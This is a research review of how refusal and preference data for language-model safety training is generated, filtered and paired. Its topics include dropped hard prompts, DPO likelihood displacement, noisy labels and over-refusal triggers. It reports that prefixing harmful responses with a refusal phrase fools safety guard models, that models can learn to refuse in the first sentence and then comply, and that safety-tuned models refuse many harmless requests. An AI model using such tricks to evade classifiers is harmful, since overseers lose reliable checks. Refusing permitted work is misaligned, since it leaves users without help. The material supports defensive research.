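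Another option is a base model, which has had no refusal training. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) says that the Qwen team at Alibaba used base models to write unsafe responses for a safety classifier because safety-trained chat models rarely produce any. But base models haven't learned to answer questions well either, and *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) reports that their output is not reliably coherent or even harmful. That paper's dataset includes only outputs that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, so it leaves out any harm the classifier can't recognise. Pairing a rambling answer with a polished refusal may also teach the model to prefer fluent text instead of safe text.

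Developers can also use a smaller or older chat model with weak safety training, though its outputs are likely to be less varied. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 recent models and scored each model from 0 to 1 on how harmful and how varied its outputs were. More capable models wrote more varied harmful text (a correlation of 0.55). Their outputs also tended to be more harmful, but that correlation was weaker (0.35) and not statistically significant. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.44 for variety and 0.40 for harmfulness, while the 122-billion-parameter model scored 0.60 and 0.63.

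Attacking a strong model until it complies may not produce usable harmful responses. Ma and colleagues cite one study in which attacks reduced the quality of a model's output by up to 92%, and another in which many apparently successful jailbreaks produced invented information. Used as rejected responses in preference data, such outputs are poor examples of what the model needs to avoid.

The last workaround is to record the target model's own failures, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did, so that training addresses mistakes the model actually makes, in its own words. However, there are fewer failures to record as the model improves, which is why Meta's MART project stopped after four rounds. Recorded failures also cover only the weaknesses that the chosen prompts exposed.

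### How hard prompts go missing

When a generator fails on a prompt, a typical pipeline drops the prompt, and the finished dataset contains no sign that it is missing.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier for harmful prompts that covers 46 languages besides English. Its developers translated their English data with several language models, which typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in each language. The rate was higher in languages with little training text. Suppose a team starts with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts and loses a fifth of the harmful ones to refusals. The classifier is then trained on 800 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts in that language, so it could learn to treat the language itself as slight evidence that a prompt is safe.

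A refusal can also end up in the data as if it were a translation. The developers' first filter searched for English refusal phrases, so it missed a refusal in Swahili, which entered the data labelled harmless. Their new filter compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It drops a translation if its similarity to any of 16 standard refusals is above 0.72. Refusals in other languages scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and real translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so the two were easy to separate.

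Another of their checks, in which a second model was supposed to reject translations that had softened the original request, worked badly in some languages. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 harmful prompts that manual review found accurate, so the developers switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

The best measurement of missing prompts comes from *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026), in which the generator was too willing to comply. The team wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Qwen3-8B wrote the refusals itself after being told to refuse, and the judge model WildGuard checked them. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 of the 40,293 harmful prompts (19.88%) had no accepted refusal. The team had built the first version of the dataset the same way, without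 recording what was lost.

The team then retried the failed prompts, using up to four levels of effort in all, with a stronger instruction to refuse at the later levels. This left 79 prompts (0.20%) without an accepted refusal. They also tried a simpler repair, which attached a general refusal written for another prompt. That keeps the difficult prompt in the dataset, but the response no longer addresses what the user asked for.

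Dropping prompts matters most when the hard ones fail more often. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of the prompts are easy and produce an accepted refusal 95% of the time, while the other 20% are hard and produce one only 20% of the time. One attempt then loses a fifth of the pool, about the same as López-Ávila and colleagues lost. The share of hard prompts among those that remain is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.2}{0.8\times 0.95+0.2\times 0.2}=\frac{0.04}{0.80}=5\%$$

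Hard prompts were a fifth of the pool but are only a twentieth of the training set. The model therefore trains least on the requests it is most likely to answer, and much more on those it would refuse anyway. Wu, Fang and colleagues point out that the latter provide little training signal. A test set made by the same process would not reveal this gap, because it would be missing the same prompts.

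It isn't clear how far this happened here. López-Ávila and colleagues say only that the dropped prompts may be the hardest, and chance could explain their figures almost as well. If every prompt had the same 19.88% chance of failing on each attempt, four independent attempts would leave 0.1988⁴, or about 0.16%, without a refusal, which is close to the 0.20% they found. Their logs don't show how many prompts first got a refusal at each level, so we can't tell which prompts needed a stronger instruction and which just needed another try.

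The team also doesn't claim that filling the gap made the model safer, and training on the completed refusals alone made it decline many more harmless prompts. The result is good evidence that a pipeline can lose a fifth of its prompts unnoticed, but weaker evidence of how that loss affects the model.

### Repetition

A team that needs 50,000 prompts usually generates them in many separate batches. The generator has no memory of earlier batches, so it keeps returning to its most probable outputs, as *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) explains. More random sampling varies the wording but does little to vary the ideas. A crowd of human writers avoids some of this repetition because people differ from each other.

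A tendency to refuse can make the repetition worse. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o wrote harmful comments for online discussions. When given only the discussion, it tended to refuse, and its comments varied little. Having it write as invented users restored much of the variety in both vocabulary and type of harm.

Researchers usually measure variety by comparing embeddings. *WildTeaming at Scale*, for instance, counted two attacks as different only if their similarity was below 0.75. Ma and colleagues used a score for a whole set of n texts:

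$$D = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Here e_i is the embedding of text i, N_k(i) is the set of the k texts most similar to it, with k = 16, and cos is the cosine similarity. A dataset of near-copies scores close to 0. They also measured how many short word sequences the texts shared, and what fraction of the topics found in the data each model covered. The three measures had correlations of only about 0.5 with each other, so a dataset can look varied by one and repetitive by another.

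The results for three automated attack methods in *WildTeaming at Scale* show how large the disagreement can be. The table covers successful attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B.

| Attack method | Average similarity between attacks | Distinct clusters of tactics |
|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 0.527 | 55 |
| PAIR | 0.530 | 27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.969 | 36 |

WildTeaming and PAIR score almost the same on embedding similarity, yet WildTeaming used twice as many tactics. AutoDAN's attacks are nearly copies of one another but contain more tactics than PAIR's, perhaps because AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreaks that each combine several. The number of tactics is probably the more useful measure for refusal tuning, since embeddings reflect the subject of a request as well as its disguise.

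*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) compares 10,000 examples of synthetic chat with 10,000 examples of real text. The average overlap in two-word sequences between examples was 0.012 for the synthetic chat and 0.0037 for the real text, so the synthetic examples repeated each other's phrases about three times as much. The synthetic examples' embeddings also formed several dense clusters, a sign that the generator kept producing the same few kinds of message. When a model rewrote real examples, the overlap was 0.0038, almost as low as in the originals. None of this data was harmful, but the cause of the repetition isn't specific to ordinary chat.

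Developers without suitable real text have to make the generator produce varied text. The Qwen team gave the generator one keyword at a time within each category of harm. HaloGuard's developers divided harm into 2,416 subcategories, reasoning that a broad instruction produces only a few typical examples. López-Ávila and colleagues compared each new prompt with earlier ones on the same point and regenerated it if they were too similar. After three failures, they left that prompt out. This removes near-copies but leaves the fewest prompts on the points where the generator's output varies least.

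### Real attacks and generated ones

Even a varied set of generated prompts may not resemble what people type. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes synthetic prompts as grammatically uniform and too explicit about intent. A classifier trained on them can learn to recognise machine-written text instead of harm. Translation makes this worse because models tend to turn slang and fragments into polite, complete sentences.

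Length can also reveal that a prompt is synthetic. HaloGuard's developers found that models tended to write longer prompts than requested, while López-Ávila and colleagues had to correct a bias towards short ones. The 200 harmful prompts in *The Safety Operator* were all direct requests of 12 to 14 words. That uniformity is useful in an experiment, but a model trained only on such prompts would learn little about rambling requests or ones whose purpose is hidden.

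*WildTeaming at Scale* compares real attacks with generated ones by the number of tactics in each prompt. Jailbreaks from real chat logs averaged 6.26 tactics, while prompts from three automated methods averaged 4.64 (PAIR), 4.68 (TAP) and 3.93 (PAP). The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it included only the real prompts that worked, which were probably the more elaborate ones. The automated methods also date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer methods may do better.

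The gap may help explain why Llama 2, after training on WildJailbreak, resisted new attacks made by the same process much better than it resisted public, human-written templates.

Anthropic's classifiers are the best evidence that synthetic data can still protect against real attackers. To make their generated prompts more varied, Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased them and combined them with known jailbreak techniques. They then invited 405 people to attack a model protected by an early version of the classifiers, offering rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got the model to answer all ten restricted questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

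That early version also blocked far too many harmless requests. A later one stopped over 95% of jailbreaks kept out of training, compared with 14% for the model alone, and raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. These results may not transfer fully to refusal tuning, because the classifiers are separate models that cover a narrow subject, and because Anthropic had a helpful-only model to write the data and contractors to supply harmless examples.

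### Legal and safety limits

Some material is too dangerous to produce or keep, even for safety training. Making or possessing sexual material involving children is a crime in many countries, although laws differ on whether they cover written text. Accurate instructions for chemical or biological weapons would be dangerous if they leaked, and a dataset of thousands would be worse than a single answer. HaloGuard puts both subjects in its "critical" tier, which allows no harmful requests and leaves little room for harmless ones on neighbouring topics.

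Whether a dataset needs harmful responses depends on its format. HaloGuard classifies only prompts, so its training set needs requests for dangerous material but not the material itself. Supervised refusal data doesn't need the material either, but a preference pair with a harmful rejected response requires someone to generate and store that response. For the most severe harms, this is a good reason to prefer supervised refusals to preference pairs, regardless of which is better training data.

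A classifier that screens outputs also needs examples of harmful answers, and Anthropic generated these for its work on weapons. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their approach out of the paper for security reasons. This is sensible, but it limits how far outsiders can check or reproduce the data for the harms that matter most.

Developers who use another company's model also face contractual limits. Ma and colleagues based their harm categories partly on the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, so anyone who asks those companies' models for examples in these categories is requesting text that the policies restrict. They may need permission even for safety research.

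Reading violent or abusive text for hours can distress human reviewers. Judge models can do much of the reviewing, but the Amharic trial showed that someone still has to check their judgments. Specialist subjects also need reviewers with expertise that Anthropic's crowdworkers may have lacked.

Harmful prompts can be sensitive even without harmful answers. López-Ávila and colleagues plan to release their political dataset only for safety research, because its harmful prompts contain manipulative material and someone could adapt the process that generated them to produce more.

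## Why preference pairs can teach the wrong lesson

After collecting refusals and harmful answers, a developer has to combine them into preference pairs. DPO learns from any difference between the two responses in a pair, and safety is rarely the only one. One response may come from a more capable model, be ten times as long, or open with an apology. If a feature like this predicts which response is chosen, training can lower the loss without making the model much safer.

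### Where the two responses come from

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and changed only the source of the responses. They gave the same supervised fine-tuning to six pretrained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They built seven sets of preference pairs from the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and used DPO to train a separate copy of each model on each set.

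In the table, "own" means the model in training wrote the response. A reward model picked the responses listed as "best" and "worst". The averages are calculated from the six published rates.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average attack success | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred, from the dataset | Own | 57% | 31% to 69% |
| A larger model's | Own | 55% | 33% to 69% |
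| GPT-4o's | Own | 54% | 30% to 66% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | 28% | 3% to 45% |
| Human-preferred, from the dataset | The dataset's own rejected response | 26% | 4% to 41% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 22% | 4% to 39% |
| Best of several own responses | Worst of the same responses | 14% | 1% to 29% |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rate was 29% with self-generated pairs and 66% when GPT-4o supplied the chosen responses.

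Each rate comes from only the first 100 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of openly harmful requests. A rate of 30% therefore has a margin of error of about 9 points, and a gap such as 27% against 30% for Qwen-2-7B could easily be chance. The gap between 29% and 66% is far too large to be chance, and the team found the same pattern with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF. But the test doesn't cover disguised requests. The results table also has no figures for the models before DPO, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o's responses made the models worse or just failed to improve them.

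A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that the model refuses. In the same study, 66% of outputs from Llama-2-7B trained on its own responses lacked a standard refusal phrase, though GPT-4o rated only 10% as fully harmful. Some of the rest were refusals in unusual words, but others may have been vague or useless answers.

The method of making preference pairs changed a model's average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness by no more than two points. These scores come from separate training runs on 10,000 general prompts, so they show that mixing sources does little damage in ordinary preference training, but they don't show whether the safety-trained models kept their abilities.

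In Wang and colleagues' results, a fixed link between source and label looks more harmful than a variety of sources, although they conclude that data from several models is the problem. In the three worst sets, the chosen response always came from one source and the rejected response from another, so the source alone was enough to predict the label. In the other four, a person or a reward model chose between the responses by comparing them. The pool of 11 models had the most sources and still ranked second.

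The fixed link also means that no response is checked for safety. If the model's own response was already a refusal, pairing it with a GPT-4o refusal would teach the model to prefer GPT-4o's style of refusing.

### Signs of a shortcut

When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there, whereas it fell slowly with self-generated pairs. DPO gives almost no weight to a pair whose loss is near zero, so most of the three passes through the 10,000 pairs with GPT-4o responses must have taught the model very little.

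The team then trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped on the self-generated pairs. This doesn't prove that the models used a shortcut, since a simple classifier could also separate plain refusals from plain answers. The stronger evidence is that the pairs were easy to tell apart and the loss vanished, yet the model still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

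Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier could separate the chosen and rejected responses moderately well, so making pairs harder to separate didn't always help. When the classifier could barely separate them, the chosen response may have been hardly any safer than the rejected one, which would give the model a weak or contradictory signal.

Wang and colleagues couldn't identify the feature that the models relied on. With pairs that set human-preferred responses against the model's own, attack success was 51%. Removing stray formatting, such as speaker labels and bullet points, raised it to 60%. Keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. With only 100 test prompts, either change could be due to chance. The models may also have relied on several features at once, in which case removing one would leave the others.

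### How a refusal loses probability

Even with the right label on a pair, the DPO loss can fall while the refusal becomes less likely, as in outcome B of the earlier example. The gradient shows when this happens. Let g_w be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that log-probability fastest. Let g_l be the same for the rejected response, and let z be the value inside σ in the loss. Then

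$$\nabla\,\text{loss} = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

A training step therefore moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what one small step does to each response:

$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

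C is the step size times βσ(−z), which is positive. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the gap widens and the loss falls. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever g_w · g_l is greater than ‖g_w‖². This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger.

For example, suppose that C is 1, ‖g_w‖² is 1, ‖g_l‖² is 9 and g_w · g_l is 2. The refusal's log-probability changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the harmful answer's by 2 − 9 = −7. The gap grows by 6 even though the refusal becomes less likely. If the two squared norms were swapped, both responses would become more likely, including the harmful one. Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns when they trained models on summarisation, and report that the rejected gradient is often the larger one.

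When the chosen response loses probability, other responses gain it. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls this loss likelihood displacement, and describes it as catastrophic when the probability moves to a response with a very different or opposite meaning. In the paper's smallest example, which uses one prompt and one-word responses, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

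This happens because a model represents each token as a vector, and the update moves the model's output along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Both vectors probably contain a component for negation, which largely cancels out in the subtraction. The remainder can point towards words that are unrelated to refusing or even mean the opposite.

Two refusals of the same request resemble each other in the same way. This probably explains the fall in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate described earlier, since most of its pairs contained two refusals. Gemma-2B-IT's rate also fell, from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models refused less often on prompts outside the training set. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered refusal rates, and so did training only on pairs of two answers.

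To find the pairs responsible, the team derived a similarity score from the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors it computes at each token before predicting the next one:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score means the model represents the two responses as more alike. On subsets of 512 pairs from a general preference dataset, a higher score always went with a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the fall. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other studies that also attribute displacement to similar responses but measure similarity differently.

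For the safety data, the team kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates, while training on the full dataset lowered them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when the team kept more. This is one of the clearest cases of more pairs of the same kind making a model less safe.

Displacement doesn't always lead to harmful answers. *Suan* used supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca to train base models from eight families, then applied DPO. The paper tracked the probability of the preferred responses in Gemma 2, where it fell sharply. Yet across the eight families, DPO had some of the best harmlessness scores in the comparison, but also more over-refusal and lower-quality answers. The displaced probability may have gone mostly to other refusals or to unhelpful text. At a very low β of 0.01, DPO damaged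 the text so badly that its attack success rate no longer measured safety.

### Separate terms for the refusal and the harmful answer

One remedy is to stop making the two responses share a single gap. Zhao and colleagues, in their work on dual-objective optimisation, trace DPO's weakness in refusal training partly to the shared weight σ(−z). Once the harmful answer has become much less likely, the weight is small and DPO almost stops teaching the refusal, even if the refusal is still improbable. Their replacement has two terms:

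$$\text{loss} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, y_{l,<k})\;-\;\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\,\Delta_l)$$

The first term trains the model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. It is ordinary supervised training on the refusal, except that the model is also given the opening of the harmful answer, y_{l,<k}, cut off at a random point. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model. Its effect fades as that probability falls, while the refusal term keeps its full weight throughout.

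Unlike DPO, the new loss scores outcomes A and B of the earlier example differently. If we leave out the opening of the harmful answer for simplicity, the new loss starts at 53.9 and falls to 39.0 in outcome A, but only to 46.6 in outcome B. Training therefore favours outcome A, in which the refusal becomes more likely.

A second version of the method gives extra weight to the tokens most important for refusing, such as "Sorry" or a "However" that changes an answer into a refusal. Each token's weight depends on how much more likely it is under a safer model, such as one already trained with DPO, than under the reference model. In both versions, most of the total loss comes from ordinary Alpaca examples, which help preserve the model's general ability.

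Zhao and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B with attacks that force the first 3 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Both versions kept attack success low at every length. Some of the improvement probably comes from the recovery examples, which use the same idea as the 256 examples from Qi and colleagues, rather than from separating the two terms.

The method still needs harmful answers. The team fine-tuned a copy of the model on a small set of them, used that copy to generate the rest, and checked the results by hand.

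A simpler fix is to add a supervised term for the chosen response to the normal DPO loss. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, this prevented the fall in refusal rates, but filtering the pairs raised the rates further. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the drift penalty from which DPO is derived. The new loss reduced displacement in tests, though the paper proves only that its condition on the penalty is necessary, not that it is sufficient. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants reliably beat the original. Developers probably shouldn't expect a new loss function to make up for flawed pairs.

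### Short refusals and long harmful answers

Refusals are usually short and harmful answers long. Since log-probabilities add up over tokens, the same per-token change shifts the answer's total much more than the refusal's. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens and a harmful answer has 400. Raising the log-probability of every refusal token by 0.05 widens the gap between the two totals by 1, while lowering that of every answer token by 0.05 widens it by 20. The DPO loss can therefore fall almost entirely through small changes to the answer, with little effect on the refusal.

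A long rejected response may also make displacement worse. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, the pairs with the highest similarity scores often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. This is partly because, for Llama-3-8B on the general dataset, more than 99% of the inner products between the hidden embeddings of two responses were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. The safety experiment used a length-adjusted score so that the filter would not simply select pairs by length.

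A refusal paired with a detailed harmful answer has the clear contrast in meaning that a good pair needs, but the two responses also differ in length, which can distort training. Some methods related to DPO compare the average log-probability per token instead of the sum, which removes the simplest form of the problem.

However, length doesn't explain the results in *More is Less*. In the pairs that set human-preferred responses against the model's own, the rejected responses were much longer on average for safety prompts but shorter for general prompts, where the same pairing did no harm. Length was therefore a plausible cause, but when Wang and colleagues made the average lengths similar, attack success only fell from 51% to 49%. The test was rough, since equal averages still allow large differences within individual pairs.

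### Labels that only mean "less harmful"

The preferred response in a pair can itself be harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), which many researchers have used for safety training. They read about 4,200 of the 42,000 chosen responses in its harmlessness section and sorted them into three groups.

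| Chosen response | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: it refuses, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: it is nonsense, repeats the question or misunderstands it | 44.5% |
| Harmful: it answers the request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

Only about one in eight chosen responses was the kind a developer would want a model to imitate. This supports the earlier explanation of why fine-tuning on the preferred responses in older datasets gave poor protection. Each conversation was read by only one of the audit's authors, so the shares depend on their individual judgement.

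Anthropic's open-ended instructions also left the annotators with no shared definition of harm. Some asked about violent crime, while another asked the model what it would spell with alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't record severity, so a pair about soup counts as much as a pair about violence. Anthropic's own reviewers agreed only moderately, even on the same conversation.

DPO is sensitive to such disagreement because it gives more weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model's ranking. Suppose the model has learned the right order well enough for the value inside σ to be 2 on a correctly labelled pair. If an annotator had swapped the labels, the value would be −2. The correct pair has a weight of about 0.12 and the swapped one 0.88, so one wrong label can affect the update about as much as seven right ones.

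A modified loss can correct for random mistakes. It is one of the methods that Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, applied to safety data. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the loss for each pair becomes

$$-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(z)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that correct labels would have given. The correction assumes that every pair has the same probability ε of being mislabelled and that the developer knows ε. The first assumption fails for judgements of harm, because people disagree far more about insults or drugs than about murder.

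Chehbouni and colleagues also tested what models learn from these labels. They used DPO to train GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, older models chosen because they had little or no earlier safety training. After training on the full dataset, the models refused 44% to 63% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but also 16% to 34% of its safe ones. After training on the helpful section alone, they refused less than 2% of the unsafe prompts.

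Some of that apparent safety was a failure to understand the question. GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its responses, often to apologise for not understanding. The team detected refusals by searching for set phrases, so it may have counted some of these apologies as refusals.

The models also learned to associate certain groups of people with harm. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe questions about discrimination that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Terms for some minority groups appeared more often in the harmlessness section than in the helpful one, and the labels didn't show that a request's harm came from something other than the group it mentioned.

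### Judge models and refusal phrases

Developers increasingly replace human annotators with judge models, often safety guards, which are classifiers built to detect harmful prompts and responses. Guards can also learn a shortcut, treating a refusal as a sign that a response is safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited the training data of two guards. In WildGuardMix, which was used to train WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "unharmful". In the data for GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals had the label "harmful".

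Developers often get harmless examples from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without safety training, so the source of a response predicts its label, as with the GPT-4o pairs. A guard's training data then contains almost no responses that open with a refusal but go on to give the harmful information.

Feng and colleagues inserted a refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", at the start of responses that people had labelled harmful, and left the rest of each response unchanged. The table shows how often at least one of three such refusals changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. For comparison, the last column gives the rate for three sentences that don't refuse, including the statement that Paris is the capital of France. All figures are shares of the same 282 responses.

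| Guard | Caught before any change | Verdict changed by a refusal | Verdict changed by another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Adding one apologetic refusal to harmful responses made WildGuard miss more than half of those it had previously caught. On another test set, refusals added at the end of the response changed its verdict 59.4% of the time. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers haven't published their training data, had the same weakness to a lesser degree. Smaller versions of a guard model were generally more vulnerable than larger ones.

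The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2, a dataset with 5,200 extra harmless responses that warn, redirect or offer other help as well as refusing. This variety makes a refusal phrase a less reliable sign that a response is harmless. The guards differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't prove that the data caused the difference.

Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining, by switching off the components most involved in the shortcut, between 0.7% and 8.6% of those they examined. Across seven guards, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while accuracy on unmodified responses barely changed.

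These mistakes can enter preference data whenever a guard decides which response is safe. Suppose a model writes two harmful answers to the same request, one direct and one that starts with an apology. The pipeline should discard both, but if the guard misses the harm in the apologetic one, the pipeline uses it as the chosen response and the direct one as the rejected response. The clearest difference is the apology, so the pair teaches the model to refuse in its first sentence and then comply.

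SafeDPO, one of the methods that *Suan* tested, drops a pair if both responses are unsafe and swaps the labels if only the preferred one is. If the guard misses a harmful response, SafeDPO can keep a pair it should have dropped, or fail to swap the labels and leave a harmful response preferred over a safe one. The same guard may also score the finished model, in which case the test would miss the harm that the training data had taught.

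How often this happens is unknown. Feng and colleagues inserted the refusals themselves, and only 0.58% of the refusals in GuardReasoner's data were harmful. Harmful refusals may be more common when a developer samples many responses and keeps those that pass the guard, since that process selects for the guard's mistakes.

### Which pairs seem to work

The evidence favours pairing a harmful answer with a real refusal or another safe and useful response. Developers should check each response separately, since a preference label doesn't establish that the chosen one is safe. If the responses come from several models, each model should supply some chosen and some rejected ones. Developers can also track the chosen response's log-probability during training to detect displacement that isn't visible in the loss. Keeping the two responses similar in length is probably worthwhile, but the evidence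 for this is weaker.

The main conflict is over training a model on its own responses. This produced the safest models in *More is Less* but reduced refusals in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In the latter, pairs drawn from many models and labelled by human raters caused no displacement. The starting models may explain the difference. *Unintentional Unalignment* sampled two responses from chat models that already refused most requests, so often neither response was harmful. *More is Less* used less thoroughly trained models, sampled several responses and kept the best and worst, which makes a clear difference in safety between the two more likely.

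Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' results also seem to contradict *More is Less*. Their pairs had the same fixed link between source and label as the worst sets in the table, yet training on them reduced attack success. This may be because each of their pairs also contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one. No experiment here varies the source of the responses while keeping that contrast fixed, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

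Alami and colleagues report the most favourable result for existing preference data. Preference training on filtered PKU-SafeRLHF pairs raised Falcon 11B's safety score from 57.64% to 99.90%, though its mathematical ability declined. In *More is Less*, training on the dataset's original pairs left attack success at 22% or more for five of the six models. Both the filtering and the choice of judge may explain some of the difference. Alami and colleagues scored safety with Llama Guard 3 8B, which flagged only 62% and 51% of the harmful responses in Feng and colleagues' two main test sets. The same guard rated the model before training, so much of the improvement is probably real. But the trained model could still give a fair number of harmful answers and score 99.90% with this judge, especially if it had learned to begin them with a refusal.

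## How safety data causes over-refusal, and what corrects it

Harmful prompts consist mostly of harmless words. A request for help with faking customer reviews may include "Can you help me" and mention a video, actors and a product. If the training data pairs every such prompt with a refusal, a model can lower its loss by linking refusal to any of those words. It may then decline to help someone film a genuine advertisement. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

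Safety data can strongly link a single word to refusal. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 harmful training prompts and 2 of 20,000 general prompts contain the word "kill". Refusal is then the right response to 50 of the 52 prompts containing "kill", or 96%. Adding another 20,000 general prompts would add about two more harmless uses and lower the figure only to 93%. Adding fifty harmless prompts about killing a Python process or killing time instead would lower it to 49%, and the model would have to use the rest of the prompt to decide whether to refuse.

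### Testing for triggers

Xue and colleagues looked for triggers in a small dataset of harmful prompts and refusals. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to remove the harm while keeping the rest of the content. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one legally. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions to make them differ more from the originals.

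The team fine-tuned an "uncensored" copy of Llama 3 8B, which rarely refused anything, with the loss

$$L=\alpha\sum_{\text{harmful}}\ell(x,\text{refusal})\;+\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}}\ell(x,\text{answer})$$

Here ℓ is the ordinary supervised loss for one example, and α is the weight on the refusals. When α is 1, the model trains only on refusals. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless rewrites.

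| Harmless version of a training prompt | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest rewrite | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

With refusals alone, the model refused nearly everything, so that result is little help in identifying triggers. The last column is more informative because refusals became less common as the wording became less like the harmful prompts. But the model still refused 45% of the loosest versions, so it had probably also become more likely to refuse in general.

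The team found a similar pattern in Llama 2's activations. On average, the harmless prompts that the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This is a correlation, but it fits the results for the rewrites.

### Matched examples and general ones

If harmless wording causes the problem, harmless examples with the same wording should help correct it. Xue and colleagues turned the rewrites into 248 training examples with helpful answers, and compared them with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. The refusal data was the same in both cases. These are the results for the uncensored Llama 3.

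| Test | Before | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts refused* | | | |
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| *Harmful prompts answered* | | | |
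| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80.0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

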